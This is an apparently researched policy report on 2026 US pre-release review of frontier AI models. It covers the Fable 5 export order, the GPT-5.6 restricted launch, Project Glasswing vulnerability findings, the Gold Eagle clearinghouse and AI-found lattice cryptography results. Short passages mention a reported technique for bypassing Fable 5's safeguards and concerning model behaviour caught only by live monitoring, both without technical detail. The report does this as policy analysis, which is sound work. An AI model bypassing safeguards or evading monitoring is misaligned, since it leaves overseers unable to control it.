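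Anthropic introduced a 24-hour review of Mythos Preview's behaviour before letting it work more widely as an agent inside the company. The most concerning behaviour appeared only afterwards, during monitored internal use, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. Long tasks on connected systems were hard to test in a day. The institute concludes that testing before deployment is still necessary, but that control should depend more on gradual deployment, live monitoring and repeated authorisation.

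That argument is persuasive for a model that stays on the developer's servers, where the company can restrict it if something goes wrong. It is much weaker for an open-weight model, because testing before release may be the only chance to act on what testers find. Governments could ask to see closed models before wide internal use, as AISI did with early checkpoints of Mythos 5, and return to them after launch with better tools and more time.

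## Whether voluntary review stays voluntary

Executive Order 14409 lets American developers refuse any request to show officials an unreleased model. Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, thinks this freedom exists "in name only". In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, he argues that officials now set the standards for a new model, choose who gets it early and decide when the public can have it, all without a vote in Congress. He accepts that no single step created a licensing system, but thinks the steps together amount to one.

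People with quite different politics agree with him. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls the order a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime", and Americans for Responsible Innovation's *A Federal Framework for Governing Frontier AI* also describes a de facto licensing scheme. Third Way writes that a standing government veto over releases is "already the status quo". These groups are all reacting to the same few weeks of events, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

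No published American rule requires developers to get approval before releasing a model. One way to judge whether approval is required in practice is to ask whether a developer could decline officials' requests, what it would lose by declining, and what law the government would use against it.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 to everyone and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, AISI, private testers and the company's staff had spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable 5's safeguards before the launch.

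This cooperation did not satisfy the administration. According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, an official told Axios that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department that required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own employees, could use either model. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). The letter threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties", the Miami Herald reported. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

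Anthropic wrote that the letter cited national security but gave no details of the concern. The legal provisions the letter relied on explain little more. One covers military-intelligence uses in countries such as Russia and China, but as Harvard Law Review points out, the order applied to foreigners of every nationality and did not say which military-intelligence uses the models had. The other allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security.

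Two more specific reasons came out later. Amazon researchers had reported a way to bypass some of Fable 5's safeguards, a finding that officials took seriously and Anthropic considered minor. An official also told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks. Which reason was decisive matters a lot, because a developer can fix its safeguards but can't secure the government's systems by changing its model. If officials mainly wanted time to prepare, Anthropic would have lost its launch even with perfect safeguards.

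Anthropic obeyed the order but disputed it. It argued that a narrow flaw was no reason to recall a product with hundreds of millions of users, and that applying the same standard to every company would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, but its general point is hard to deny, since no developer claims to have safeguards that nobody can bypass.

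### How access returned

Lutnick relented in two steps. On 26 June he wrote to Anthropic that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5, according to Tech Policy Press. The letter did not exempt Fable 5, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). So for a few days a group of American organisations could use Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, while nobody outside Anthropic could use the safer Fable 5. Officials at that point seem to have cared more about who used a model than about how well it was protected.

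The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again the next day. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had meanwhile trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. It also promised the government expanded early access to important new models and their safeguards, technical staff to work beside the testers, and computing power for government research. Some of this continued older work with CAISI, but Anthropic had offered much more by the end of June than at the beginning.

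According to the same post, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI has published nothing to confirm Anthropic's account. If it is accurate, the government's own testers thought highly of the safeguards Fable 5 had when the Commerce Department forced the model off the market.

Lutnick announced that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5" (Search Engine Journal). The department also kept the power to withdraw access, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026).

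### GPT-5.6 and its first twenty customers

The National Cyber Director's office and the White House science office asked OpenAI, but did not order it, to give GPT-5.6 only to a small set of government-approved partners at first, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Axios called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. If so, officials probably asked Anthropic to pause only after Fable 5 was out, so Anthropic was probably refusing to withdraw a product rather than to delay one.

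OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month. It thought it might have to stagger the release, but it did not expect the government to approve each customer and limit the number to around 20, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). It also did not know how officials made their choices. Its executives said the company simply sent the government a list and got feedback on it (WIRED's *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*).

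The limited preview began on 26 June. OpenAI said it was acting at the government's request and objected to making such a process the long-term default, because "it keeps the best tools" from users, businesses and defenders. Sam Altman called the limited launch "bad news" in a post. But Fortune (2026) reported that the company described its own situation as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's.

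OpenAI's reason for agreeing helps show how voluntary the arrangement was. It called the preview "the strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks". OpenAI expected to reach the public sooner by accepting the restriction than by ignoring it, which only makes sense if it thought ignoring it would cause trouble. Conner is certain that the company had noticed what happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier. That is very likely, but it can't explain all of OpenAI's cooperation, because the company was already working with the administration on the release before Anthropic's models went offline.

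CAISI ran further tests during the preview while OpenAI's engineers stayed in Washington to answer questions. On 8 July, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch, and the public got the model the next day. Altman said that OpenAI had made "many changes" during its talks with officials, including Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Bessent, but did not say what they were (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S*). He thought government testing was good "as long as the process is understandable, fair and quick".

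A White House official disputed the idea of a government green light, telling Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies". This is correct as a description of the law, but hard to believe as a description of June and July. Lutnick had just used the word "approve" about Fable 5, and he wanted every relevant part of the government to have tested and approved GPT-5.6 as well, a source told Axios.

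### Who chose the early users

Nine days after the report on GPT-5.6, CNBC reported that the administration was dictating which companies and other organisations could use the latest models. The story, reproduced in ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), relies on two unnamed sources. Until then, Anthropic had chosen the members of Project Glasswing, and OpenAI those of Daybreak, a similar programme. One of the sources said that the government would now have to explicitly approve the partners in such rollouts.

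The same report connected this change to Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software flaws that the White House had launched that week. A source said the clearinghouse would put the White House in charge of which companies could have new models. A White House official again replied that the government doesn't approve releases and that all testing is voluntary.

That reply doesn't fully answer the allegation, because CNBC's sources described lists of partners, and officials can approve a list without approving a release. The 28 messages that the National Cyber Director's office withheld from Protect Democracy support the sources' account. Each identifies partners that officials had cleared, and the first was sent the day before the GPT-5.6 preview. The messages might also show whether officials ever rejected a company.

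How much this matters depends on the model. For GPT-5.6, the partner stage lasted less than two weeks, and a company left off the list soon got the model anyway. But Anthropic has never put a Mythos model on general release, so only the listed partners get Mythos 5. If officials have to clear every partner, they have something very close to a licensing power, exercised one customer at a time. For models of this kind, Representative Lori Trahan seems to have been right when she objected in June that the administration was "deciding company by company who gets access" (Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI and Anthropic Limit New AI Models to Trump-Approved Customers*).

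### The releases of autumn 2026

In August the secret framework replaced the improvised arrangements. The companies at the White House meeting on 4 August agreed to it, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026). Officials reportedly told them to submit models as close to launch-ready as possible, and to expect the models to be stored under high security with detailed logs of who used them.

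One reported term could burden participating developers much more than anything in the text of the order. Axios wrote that "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the review, and Nolan takes this to mean the developer's own staff. If so, a company that relies on its best model to write code and run experiments would lose some of that help for up to 30 days. But the phrase might instead refer to government employees.

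The first launches under the framework went fairly smoothly. On 1 September Anthropic put Fable 5.1 on general release and kept Mythos 5.1 for vetted partners (Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026)). Two days later OpenAI began a phased release of GPT-6 Astra, starting with businesses. *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that it was the company's first model to cross its own "critical" threshold for cyber abilities. By OpenAI's assessment, GPT-5.6, which officials had held back in June, was below that threshold, so on this measure Astra was the more dangerous model. There is no public sign that the government asked for the phasing this time, but officials were still clearing partners for covered models in mid-September, so they may well have been involved.

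The White House's request about AISI later that month affected a foreign tester more than any customer, since the models went on sale anyway. OpenAI then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, and officials are not known to have pressed it to do so.

The two main launches of November look like ordinary product releases. Anthropic made Fable 5.2 generally available on 9 November. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra to both paying ChatGPT users and developers on 17 November, according to *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026). Neither company is known to have held its model back at the government's request.

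Private testers can do a lot of review before anyone outside notices, as the timetable for GPT-6.2 Astra shows. The biosecurity group SecureBio received the model on 26 October, 22 days before the launch, and reported its first findings four days later (SecureBio (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*). An early variant rarely refused one kind of dangerous request when OpenAI's separate filters were off. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused every time, and SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November. Government testers could have worked during the same three weeks without delaying the launch, but it is not public whether they did.

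The lack of open conflict in the autumn therefore has two possible explanations. Officials may have stopped interfering once they had a framework, or they may now settle their demands with developers before anyone announces a release date. In July, Altman predicted that OpenAI's next release would be "much smoother" because the company now understood the process. A well-run licensing system would also produce smooth launches, so the lack of conflict is only weak evidence against Conner. It does count against his broadest claim, that the president controls when new models reach the public. Months after he made that claim, nobody has publicly identified an autumn launch that officials delayed.

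### Whether a developer could refuse

Anthropic released Fable 5 without anyone's permission, which a licensing law would not have allowed, but the government took the model away three days later. In June, developers faced something closer to a power of recall. An agency can block a model under a licensing rule by doing nothing, whereas a recall requires someone to act and then defend the decision. But a recall also disrupts customers who have already built their work around the product, as Legion had.

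The company that refused and the company that cooperated each lost about a fifth of its model's time as its newest product. Fable 5 was unavailable for 18 of the 84 days before Anthropic released its successor, Fable 5.1. OpenAI's customers waited for GPT-5.6 for 13 of the 69 days between its planned launch and the start of the GPT-6 Astra rollout.

In other respects Anthropic fared much worse. OpenAI could tell its customers what to expect and keep serving about 20 of them, while Anthropic, under threat of prosecution, lost every user within hours. The order also came at a bad time for Anthropic, because investors dislike a product that the government can shut off at short notice, and the company had filed confidentially to go public earlier that month (Fortune, 2026).

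The best evidence for Conner's claim came from Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau. At a House hearing in July, Representative Ami Bera asked him whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward voluntarily. Kessler answered that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the order's pathway, as S&P Global (2026) reported. He did not say that the bureau would punish every company that declined, but he did suggest that companies would take part because they had seen what could happen if they didn't. That makes it difficult to call the review fully voluntary.

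The June order was an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice to one company that a particular export now needs a licence. Kessler said that the State, Defense and Energy departments don't have to sign off on such letters, and that no interagency review preceded the one to Anthropic. An official can therefore stop a model very quickly, with few colleagues in a position to object.

The tool is much weaker legally. It is unclear whether using a model counts as an export at all, and Harvard Law Review notes that the export rules exempt widely distributed software, which gives a developer a plausible defence. The administration had also weakened its own position in May 2025, when it rescinded a rule that would have put some models' parameters on the list of controlled exports. A developer that sued might well win, but the ruling would probably come too late to save its launch.

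Export controls also apply only to foreigners, although Transformer argues that officials knew Anthropic would have to cut off Americans too. A developer with reliable nationality checks could refuse a request and keep serving Americans, but it would lose its foreign customers and the help of many of its own engineers. Officials did not publicly cite any legal power for the request to OpenAI, so the company could have refused it without breaking a known law.

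### Real danger or a show of power

There is a credible argument that June was an emergency and that officials acted reasonably. The models were extremely good at hacking, and the framework for reviewing them did not exist yet. A source told Axios that the government stepped in on GPT-5.6 because of its "Mythos-like" capability, not because it wanted to intervene more in general. Both sets of restrictions ended in less than three weeks. Conner concedes that the action against Anthropic "may have been legitimate" and that another administration might have done the same.

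Even David Sacks, who had fought the first draft of the order, accused Anthropic of recklessness over Fable 5 the day after the letter (The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026)). By then he had left the administration. He became less comfortable once OpenAI also had to hold back a model, and he warned that the country was abandoning its pro-innovation strategy "at our peril" (Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026)).

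The weak point in the emergency account is the lack of published evidence. Kessler told the House that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks", and named CAISI as the office that makes such assessments. The only known account of CAISI's view comes from Anthropic, which says the testers praised the safeguards. The government may have had secret evidence of something worse, but it gave Anthropic none in the letter and has published none since.

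On the other reading, the order was the latest move in the administration's quarrel with Anthropic. Earlier in June, days before the export letter, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had rejected the company's petition to lift its "supply chain risk" label, Fortune reported. RUSI describes the "singling out of Anthropic" as a public display of what the government could do. The timing is suspicious, but no public document connects the Pentagon's dispute to the Commerce Department's decision. Officials also restricted OpenAI's model, even though OpenAI had signed a contract with the Pentagon for work on classified systems, which counts against a grudge as the main explanation.

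The danger was probably the main reason for the restrictions, though the quarrel may have made officials quicker and harsher with Anthropic than they would have been with a friendlier company. The officials' motives make little difference to the next developer, because any company that wants to decline a review has to consider what the department can do with one letter. Kessler has said publicly that the tools are still available.

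On this evidence, "licensing" is too strong a word for the American system as a whole. Developers don't need official approval to launch a model, and no court has confirmed that officials can stop a launch. But "voluntary" is also misleading for a developer that wants foreign customers and whose model is as good at hacking as Mythos 5, because refusing review means risking a sudden recall. Conner's claim is strongest for models that go only to selected partners, because officials were clearing those partners by name.

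The claim would look much weaker if a developer openly declined the review, released a model of that class and sold it abroad for several months without interference. No company is known to have tried this since June.

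## How early access can inform cyber defence and cyber policy

Early access to a model that hacks well has two uses. Defenders can run the model on their own software and fix the flaws it finds before attackers have a comparable model. Officials can use what they learn about the model to change policy, for example by giving federal agencies less time to install security updates. The first use has produced a lot of data since April 2026, most of it from Anthropic's Project Glasswing, but there is much less public evidence of the second.

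### What Project Glasswing found

By 22 May, Glasswing's roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic. The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, including 400 of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Opus 4.6. On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for about 150 more organisations.

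Anthropic itself also scanned open-source software and found flaws, including one in wolfSSL, an encryption library used in billions of devices. Mythos Preview built an attack that could forge the certificates that prove a website's identity, so a fake bank site would have looked genuine. The library's maintainers have since fixed the flaw.

In October Anthropic gave much larger totals. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports at least 129,000 verified flaws from Glasswing between April and July, and another 5,500 from Anthropic's open-source scans by October. More than 33,000 of these were rated high or critical. The Glasswing figure comes from a survey of only some partners, and Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times as large. Outsiders can't check most of this, because companies rarely publish the flaws they find in their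 own products. The totals also don't show how many of the verified flaws the partners repaired.

The open-source results are easier to follow because Anthropic (2026) publishes them on a dashboard. These were the totals on 2 November:

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates that the models produced | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
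| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Repaired, as far as Anthropic knows | 629 |

Maintainers had repaired about one in eight of the flaws reported to them. In May, the figure was 75 of 530 serious flaws, or one in seven. Anthropic explained then that most of its reports were recent, that some maintainers repair flaws without announcing it, and that many were overloaded. Some had asked the company to slow down. Anthropic is still sending new reports, so their recency remains a plausible partial explanation, but a weaker one after seven months than after one.

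The security firms confirmed 94 percent of the flaws they reviewed, but that figure includes duplicates and real bugs that the maintainer won't fix, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026). Of the 5,087 reports, 3,225 went straight to maintainers without outside review. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's newer scanning service, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). They confirmed six, all of low severity, and had not yet assessed the other nine.

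VulnCheck, which sells data about flaws that attackers exploit, thinks the project looks like a "staggering failure". It counts 217 repairs in Anthropic's public ledger of findings, just 15 more than in September. The dashboard's count of 629 is probably higher because the ledger doesn't identify a flaw until its disclosure period ends. VulnCheck also traced 442 entries in the public catalogue of software flaws to Anthropic, about 0.5 percent of the year's total, and found that attackers had exploited only two of them. That could be because Mythos finds flaws that attackers don't care about, or because the project got flaws repaired before anyone published them.

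In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier complained that almost none of the flaws had been repaired and that Anthropic wanted people to trust it without seeing the details. The ledger partly addresses his criticism. For each flaw, Anthropic publishes a hash, a short code computed from the full description, and normally releases the description once the disclosure period ends. Anyone can then recompute the code to confirm that the company hasn't changed the description since.

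### How much a head start is worth

Suppose defenders repair half of their remaining known flaws every 60 days. After *t* days, the share still open is ½ raised to the power *t*/60. That is about 85 percent after 14 days, 71 percent after 30 and 35 percent after 90. People proposed these same three periods as windows for Executive Order 14409.

The table shows how much the result depends on the speed of repair.

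| Time to repair half the flaws | Open after 14 days | Open after 30 days | Open after 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 50% | 23% | 1% |
| 60 days | 85% | 71% | 35% |
| 180 days | 95% | 89% | 71% |

The share of flaws still open when a head start ends depends only on the ratio of the head start to the repair time. Either doubling a 30-day head start or repairing flaws twice as fast cuts that share from 71 percent to 50 percent. Faster repair is better where possible, because it doesn't delay anyone's access to a useful model.

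Real repairs are less regular than this. Teams fix some flaws within hours and never get to others, and the model keeps finding new ones. The speed also depends on who has to do the work:

- **Companies repairing their own code** can be very quick. In three weeks, business customers used Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws through a tool called Claude Security.
- **Open-source maintainers** took two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw that Mythos Preview had found, Anthropic wrote in May. But this average presumably covers only the flaws they had patched, and 455 of the 530 were still open.
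- **Organisations that install other people's updates** seem to be getting slower. Tenable, a security company, cites Verizon's finding that the share of vulnerabilities that organisations fully repaired fell in 2025 from 38 percent the year before.

AI can also write patches, but The Hacker News cites work by 1Password and Veracode showing that these patches may introduce new flaws, so someone still has to review them. A patch protects nobody until users install it, as Epoch AI's test with Firefox showed.

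Attackers may not get an equally good model as soon as a review ends, because open-weight models trail the best closed ones by roughly four to seven months. If defenders start on the first day and repair half their remaining flaws every 60 days, 25 percent will still be open after four months and 9 percent after seven. The months before attackers can download an equivalent model are therefore much more useful to defenders than the weeks of official review.

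During the order's 30 days, only the government has the model, so Microsoft can't start on Windows unless officials pass on what they find.

### The Gold Eagle clearinghouse

In Section 2 of the same order, the White House told the Treasury to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" within 30 days, in voluntary collaboration with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. The clearinghouse is a channel for passing on software flaws. It is supposed to stop different groups from scanning the same software, confirm that the flaws are real, and decide which to fix first.

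The clearinghouse launched on 14 July under the name Gold Eagle. The White House (2026) announced that Gold Eagle had already begun collecting and prioritising flaws from across industries. It can't make companies fix them. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) noted that the administration had not said who would run the clearinghouse day to day or how it would protect sensitive data.

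By September, it was somewhat clearer how Gold Eagle worked. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, explains that Gold Eagle checks AI-generated reports and removes duplicates. It then sends the flaws to software makers through VINCE, a Carnegie Mellon University disclosure platform that CISA already used. Companies should still report ordinary flaws through VINCE and active attacks through the existing incident channels.

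Removing duplicate reports saves maintainers time, because a maintainer who gets five reports of one bug has to read all five to discover that they match. By November Anthropic had marked about 1,650 of its own findings as duplicates of one another, and other companies' models are presumably finding many of the same flaws. In *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, Geller (2026) found that experts considered the government's promises overblown but thought Gold Eagle could help organisations decide what to repair first. CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, called for "ruthless prioritization" at a security conference in August.

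Gold Eagle is hard to judge because, as of early December, there was no known public count of the flaws it had received or the repairs it had sped up. It also doesn't add any programmers. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs thinks it has to include automated repair, CPO Magazine reported. Without automated repair or money for maintainers, a clearinghouse may only sort the list of flaws better for people who already can't keep up with it.

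Companies also have reasons to hesitate before sending the clearinghouse their worst flaws. The law that protects them from liability was due to expire on 30 September, so a company deciding in early September couldn't count on it. The NSA advises the clearinghouse, and the order contains no rule against an agency keeping a reported flaw for its own spying. The government could reassure companies by publishing a rule on this, without revealing anything to attackers.

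### Proposals for giving defenders access first

BSA, a trade group for large software companies, wants government and industry to agree on a single voluntary process for phased releases. BSA's *Giving Cyber Defenders First Access to Frontier AI Security Models* would apply it only to models that are substantially better at finding and exploiting flaws than anything else available. BSA also asks for defined roles and criteria, coordination between countries, and openness about how decisions are made, which the secret American framework lacks.

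BSA also wants the most "capable and impactful" defenders to get access first. Its members would be among them, but the argument is still good because their fixes reach everyone who uses their software. A rural hospital probably has nobody who could run the model, and most of its software comes from other companies. Help with installing updates would probably benefit it more than the access to covered models that the order mentions.

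Anthropic has replaced the original Glasswing's single level of access with three levels for approved security professionals. The first is for defensive work such as analysing malicious software, the second adds authorised attacks on a customer's network, and the third has the fewest safeguards. The Hacker News reports that when Opus 5.5 was tested on 50 simulated attack tasks, the safeguards blocked ordinary users on every task and first-level users on 46. At the second level they blocked nothing, and the model completed 34 tasks, the same number as with no safeguards. At that level, Anthropic therefore relies almost entirely on having approved the right people.

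Partners also need to be free to warn others. Quartz (2026) reported that in May Representative Josh Gottheimer argued that no organisation "should be contractually restricted from warning others" about urgent cyber risks. A bank that finds a flaw in a payment system may know of twenty competitors that use the same system. If its contract with the AI developer bars it from telling them, early access will protect only that bank.

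Developers and officials could also end the partner stage once partners had repaired most of the critical flaws in the most widely used software. They would still need to set a maximum length, or one slow maintainer could delay a release indefinitely.

### How a test result could change policy

For most policy decisions, officials need to know what a model can do, how fast and at what cost, but they don't need a list of flaws. The table lists five decisions that this information could change.

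| Decision | Result that would matter | Possible change |
|---|---|---|
| Capability threshold | Success at attacks that earlier models couldn't finish | Extra scrutiny for models at that level |
| Patching deadline for federal systems | Hours a model needs to turn a published repair into an attack | Less time to install the repair |
| Guidance to banks | Serious flaws in old banking software | Earlier replacement, or isolation from the internet |
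| Length of a staged release | Number of new serious flaws that partners report each week | A longer partner stage while the number is high |
| Retirement of old encryption | Cost of breaking a key of a given size | An earlier cut-off date |

Early access informs policy most directly through the threshold, since the NSA's classified tests determine which models are covered. But no designation is public, and Executive Order 14409 cites no particular model or score as a reason for having a threshold.

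On 10 June, CISA (2026) issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which sets patching deadlines for federal agencies. It requires them to repair high-risk flaws rapidly and lets them put off the others. According to CyberScoop, the deadline depends on how many of four risk criteria a flaw meets. If it meets all four, the agency has three days to repair it and must check whether anyone has already broken in. Agencies have 180 days, until 7 December, to start meeting these deadlines.

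Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* reports that CISA issued the directive partly because AI is finding more flaws and attackers are exploiting them sooner. These are general trends, and no public evidence links the three-day limit to a test of any one model. CISA got full access to Mythos Preview only around the day it issued the directive, so its own work with the model can hardly have shaped the deadlines much. A test of how quickly a model can turn a newly released patch into a working exploit could show whether three days is short enough.

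Financial regulators have relied on general evidence too. New York's Department of Financial Services has advised the firms it oversees to review how quickly they find and repair flaws, because frontier models "amplify the potency, scale, and speed" of finding them. Consumer Finance Monitor's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse* (2026) says future federal guidance to banks may refer to Gold Eagle. Andrew Bailey of the Bank of England used more specific evidence in his July letter to MPs, citing Anthropic's count of flaws, but he took the number from a public post.

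The GPT-5.6 launch is the closest example from 2026 of test results determining how long a staged release lasted. But CAISI published no results from its tests during the limited preview, so outsiders can't tell whether the tests shortened the delay, lengthened it or had no effect.

### Encryption as a test case

Encryption provides the clearest public evidence of research results affecting cyber policy. RSA, one of the most widely used encryption methods, relies on the difficulty of finding the two prime numbers that multiply to give a very large number. A large quantum computer could do this easily. Attackers can record encrypted messages now and read them once such a computer exists, so governments want to replace RSA well before then.

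NIST's main replacements are ML-KEM, for agreeing on secret keys, and ML-DSA, for digital signatures. Their security depends on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. An attacker has to find a grid point very close to a given position, and nobody knows a fast way to do it. Both standards use "structured" lattices, whose repeating pattern keeps the keys small but might give an attacker something extra to exploit.

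On 30 November, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography with results that an internal Claude model found. According to The Record's *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026), one paper describes a new attack and the other three support the security of some kinds of lattice systems. The proofs are written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

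The attack is a quantum algorithm that solves certain structured-lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time. As the problem gets bigger, the number of steps grows much more slowly than an exponential, but faster than any fixed power of the size. For a problem of size *n* = 1,024, a simple exponential algorithm would take 2¹⁰²⁴ steps, while a simple quasi-polynomial one, taking *n* raised to the power log₂ *n* steps, would take 2¹⁰⁰. These figures don't describe the published attack, but they show how a result can be a huge theoretical advance and still be too slow to break a system in practice.

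The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by a panel of cryptographers, concludes that the attack does not break ML-KEM or ML-DSA. The panel expects the attack to improve, however, and advises everyone to continue the move to post-quantum cryptography. The assessment is dated November, so the panel had probably seen the papers before Anthropic released them. On 3 December NIST announced that it had also assessed the results and remained confident in its standards.

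American policy on the new standards therefore stayed the same, but the quick assessment was still valuable. A bank that read only that AI had found an attack on the new encryption might have stopped its migration and stayed with RSA, which would have been worse.

That same week, US officials urged organisations to switch faster because of other, unpublished discoveries about cryptography now in use. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that these are separate from Anthropic's papers, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). US officials saw no "immediate and widespread threat". This is the best example in 2026 of specific technical findings changing official advice, but also the hardest to check. A company can't work out how much to spend on a faster switch if it doesn't know which systems are affected or how badly. Publishing the method would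 help attackers, but officials could probably name the affected key sizes or types of product without revealing much.

Public results on RSA support the same conclusion. The record for factoring an RSA challenge number had stood at 829 bits since 2020. In September 2026, engineers using AI coding agents raised it to 862 bits and, 16 days later, to 896, as PostQuantum.com reported in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026). Stephen Weis of Anthropic, who set the second record, said that many organisations with large numbers of graphics chips could now break 1,024-bit keys. In early November, Google DeepMind announced that its AI agents, guided by human experts, had found two further weaknesses in 1,024-bit RSA.

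NIST stopped allowing new signatures with keys that short at the end of 2013. The keys still in use are mostly in old equipment that nobody has replaced, so the new results are more useful for persuading the owners to replace it than for changing the rule.

A hurried switch also has risks, because new software has new bugs. Anthropic's dashboard lists a medium-severity flaw in the code that libgcrypt, a common encryption library, uses for ML-DSA signatures. A program can have such flaws even if the mathematics behind the standard it implements is sound.

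The lattice results also reveal a gap in the American review. They came from a model that Anthropic was using internally, and the order's 30-day window applies only to models that a company plans to release. For discoveries like these, a developer's promise to tell officials promptly would be more useful than access to the model a month before launch.

### Running a model or reading a good report

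The lattice results were easier to check than most reports about AI, because NIST and the panel could judge them from the papers. The proofs are in Lean, so a computer can confirm them without anyone trusting Anthropic or running its model. The experts only had to work out whether the theorems apply to the standards in use.

The panel expects the attack to improve, but the papers do not cover how soon that might happen or whether the attack could extend to ML-KEM. NIST would very much like to know both. An agency with access to the model could have its own cryptographers direct it to investigate these questions. Anthropic could do the same work and report back, but it might have other priorities.

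Agencies gain most from running a model themselves when they have systems that no outsider may see, because the developer cannot report flaws in software it has never seen. CPO Magazine mentions reports that the NSA and CISA have used Anthropic's Mythos to look for weaknesses in government code and networks.

Officials can also check for selective reporting by running the model themselves, though this is not the only way. Someone who read only that reviewers had confirmed 94 percent of the flaws they checked would expect maintainers to welcome nearly every report. The curl maintainers' experience was very different. It took a sceptical outsider and a public ledger to reveal this, but no official had to use the model.

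A bank supervisor that wants to advise firms on how fast to install updates can rely on a good report on the model, provided someone independent has checked it and the developer's staff will answer questions. The agencies that defend government networks or set capability thresholds need the model itself. Giving access to all other regulators would use up scarce technical staff for fairly little benefit.

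### Whether frontier models distract from basic security

Some security professionals think the attention to frontier models is a mistake. Most organisations suffer break-ins through stolen passwords, badly configured systems and old flaws that could have been fixed months ago. Finding another thousand flaws won't make a hospital safer if it hasn't installed last year's updates, and staff who deal with the new flaws will have less time for the old ones. Figures from Verizon and VulnCheck support this view, since organisations were already falling behind on repairs and attackers are known to have exploited only two of the flaws traced to Anthropic.

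Anthropic largely agrees about the remedy. In its May update, it advises companies to install updates faster, require a second proof of identity at login, use safer default settings and keep thorough logs. It admits that none of this advice is new. These measures also limit the damage from flaws nobody has found yet.

The best reply to the objection is that capable models make neglecting the basics more dangerous. An attacker who once needed a specialist to turn a published patch into a working attack can now use a model, so a two-month delay in patching carries more risk than it used to. Evidence of this can help a security chief get money for routine work. AI also helped motivate CISA's June directive, which is entirely about installing patches on time. Models can help prevent everyday crime too. At one Glasswing bank, Mythos Preview helped stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after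 someone had broken into a customer's email account.

The objection that basic security matters more than early access still holds for most organisations. A local utility with two IT staff should spend its next month on updates and logins rather than applying for early access to a model. The objection is much less convincing for the few companies and volunteers who maintain the software everyone else runs, because users can't install a fix until those maintainers write it.

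## Who should hold the decision

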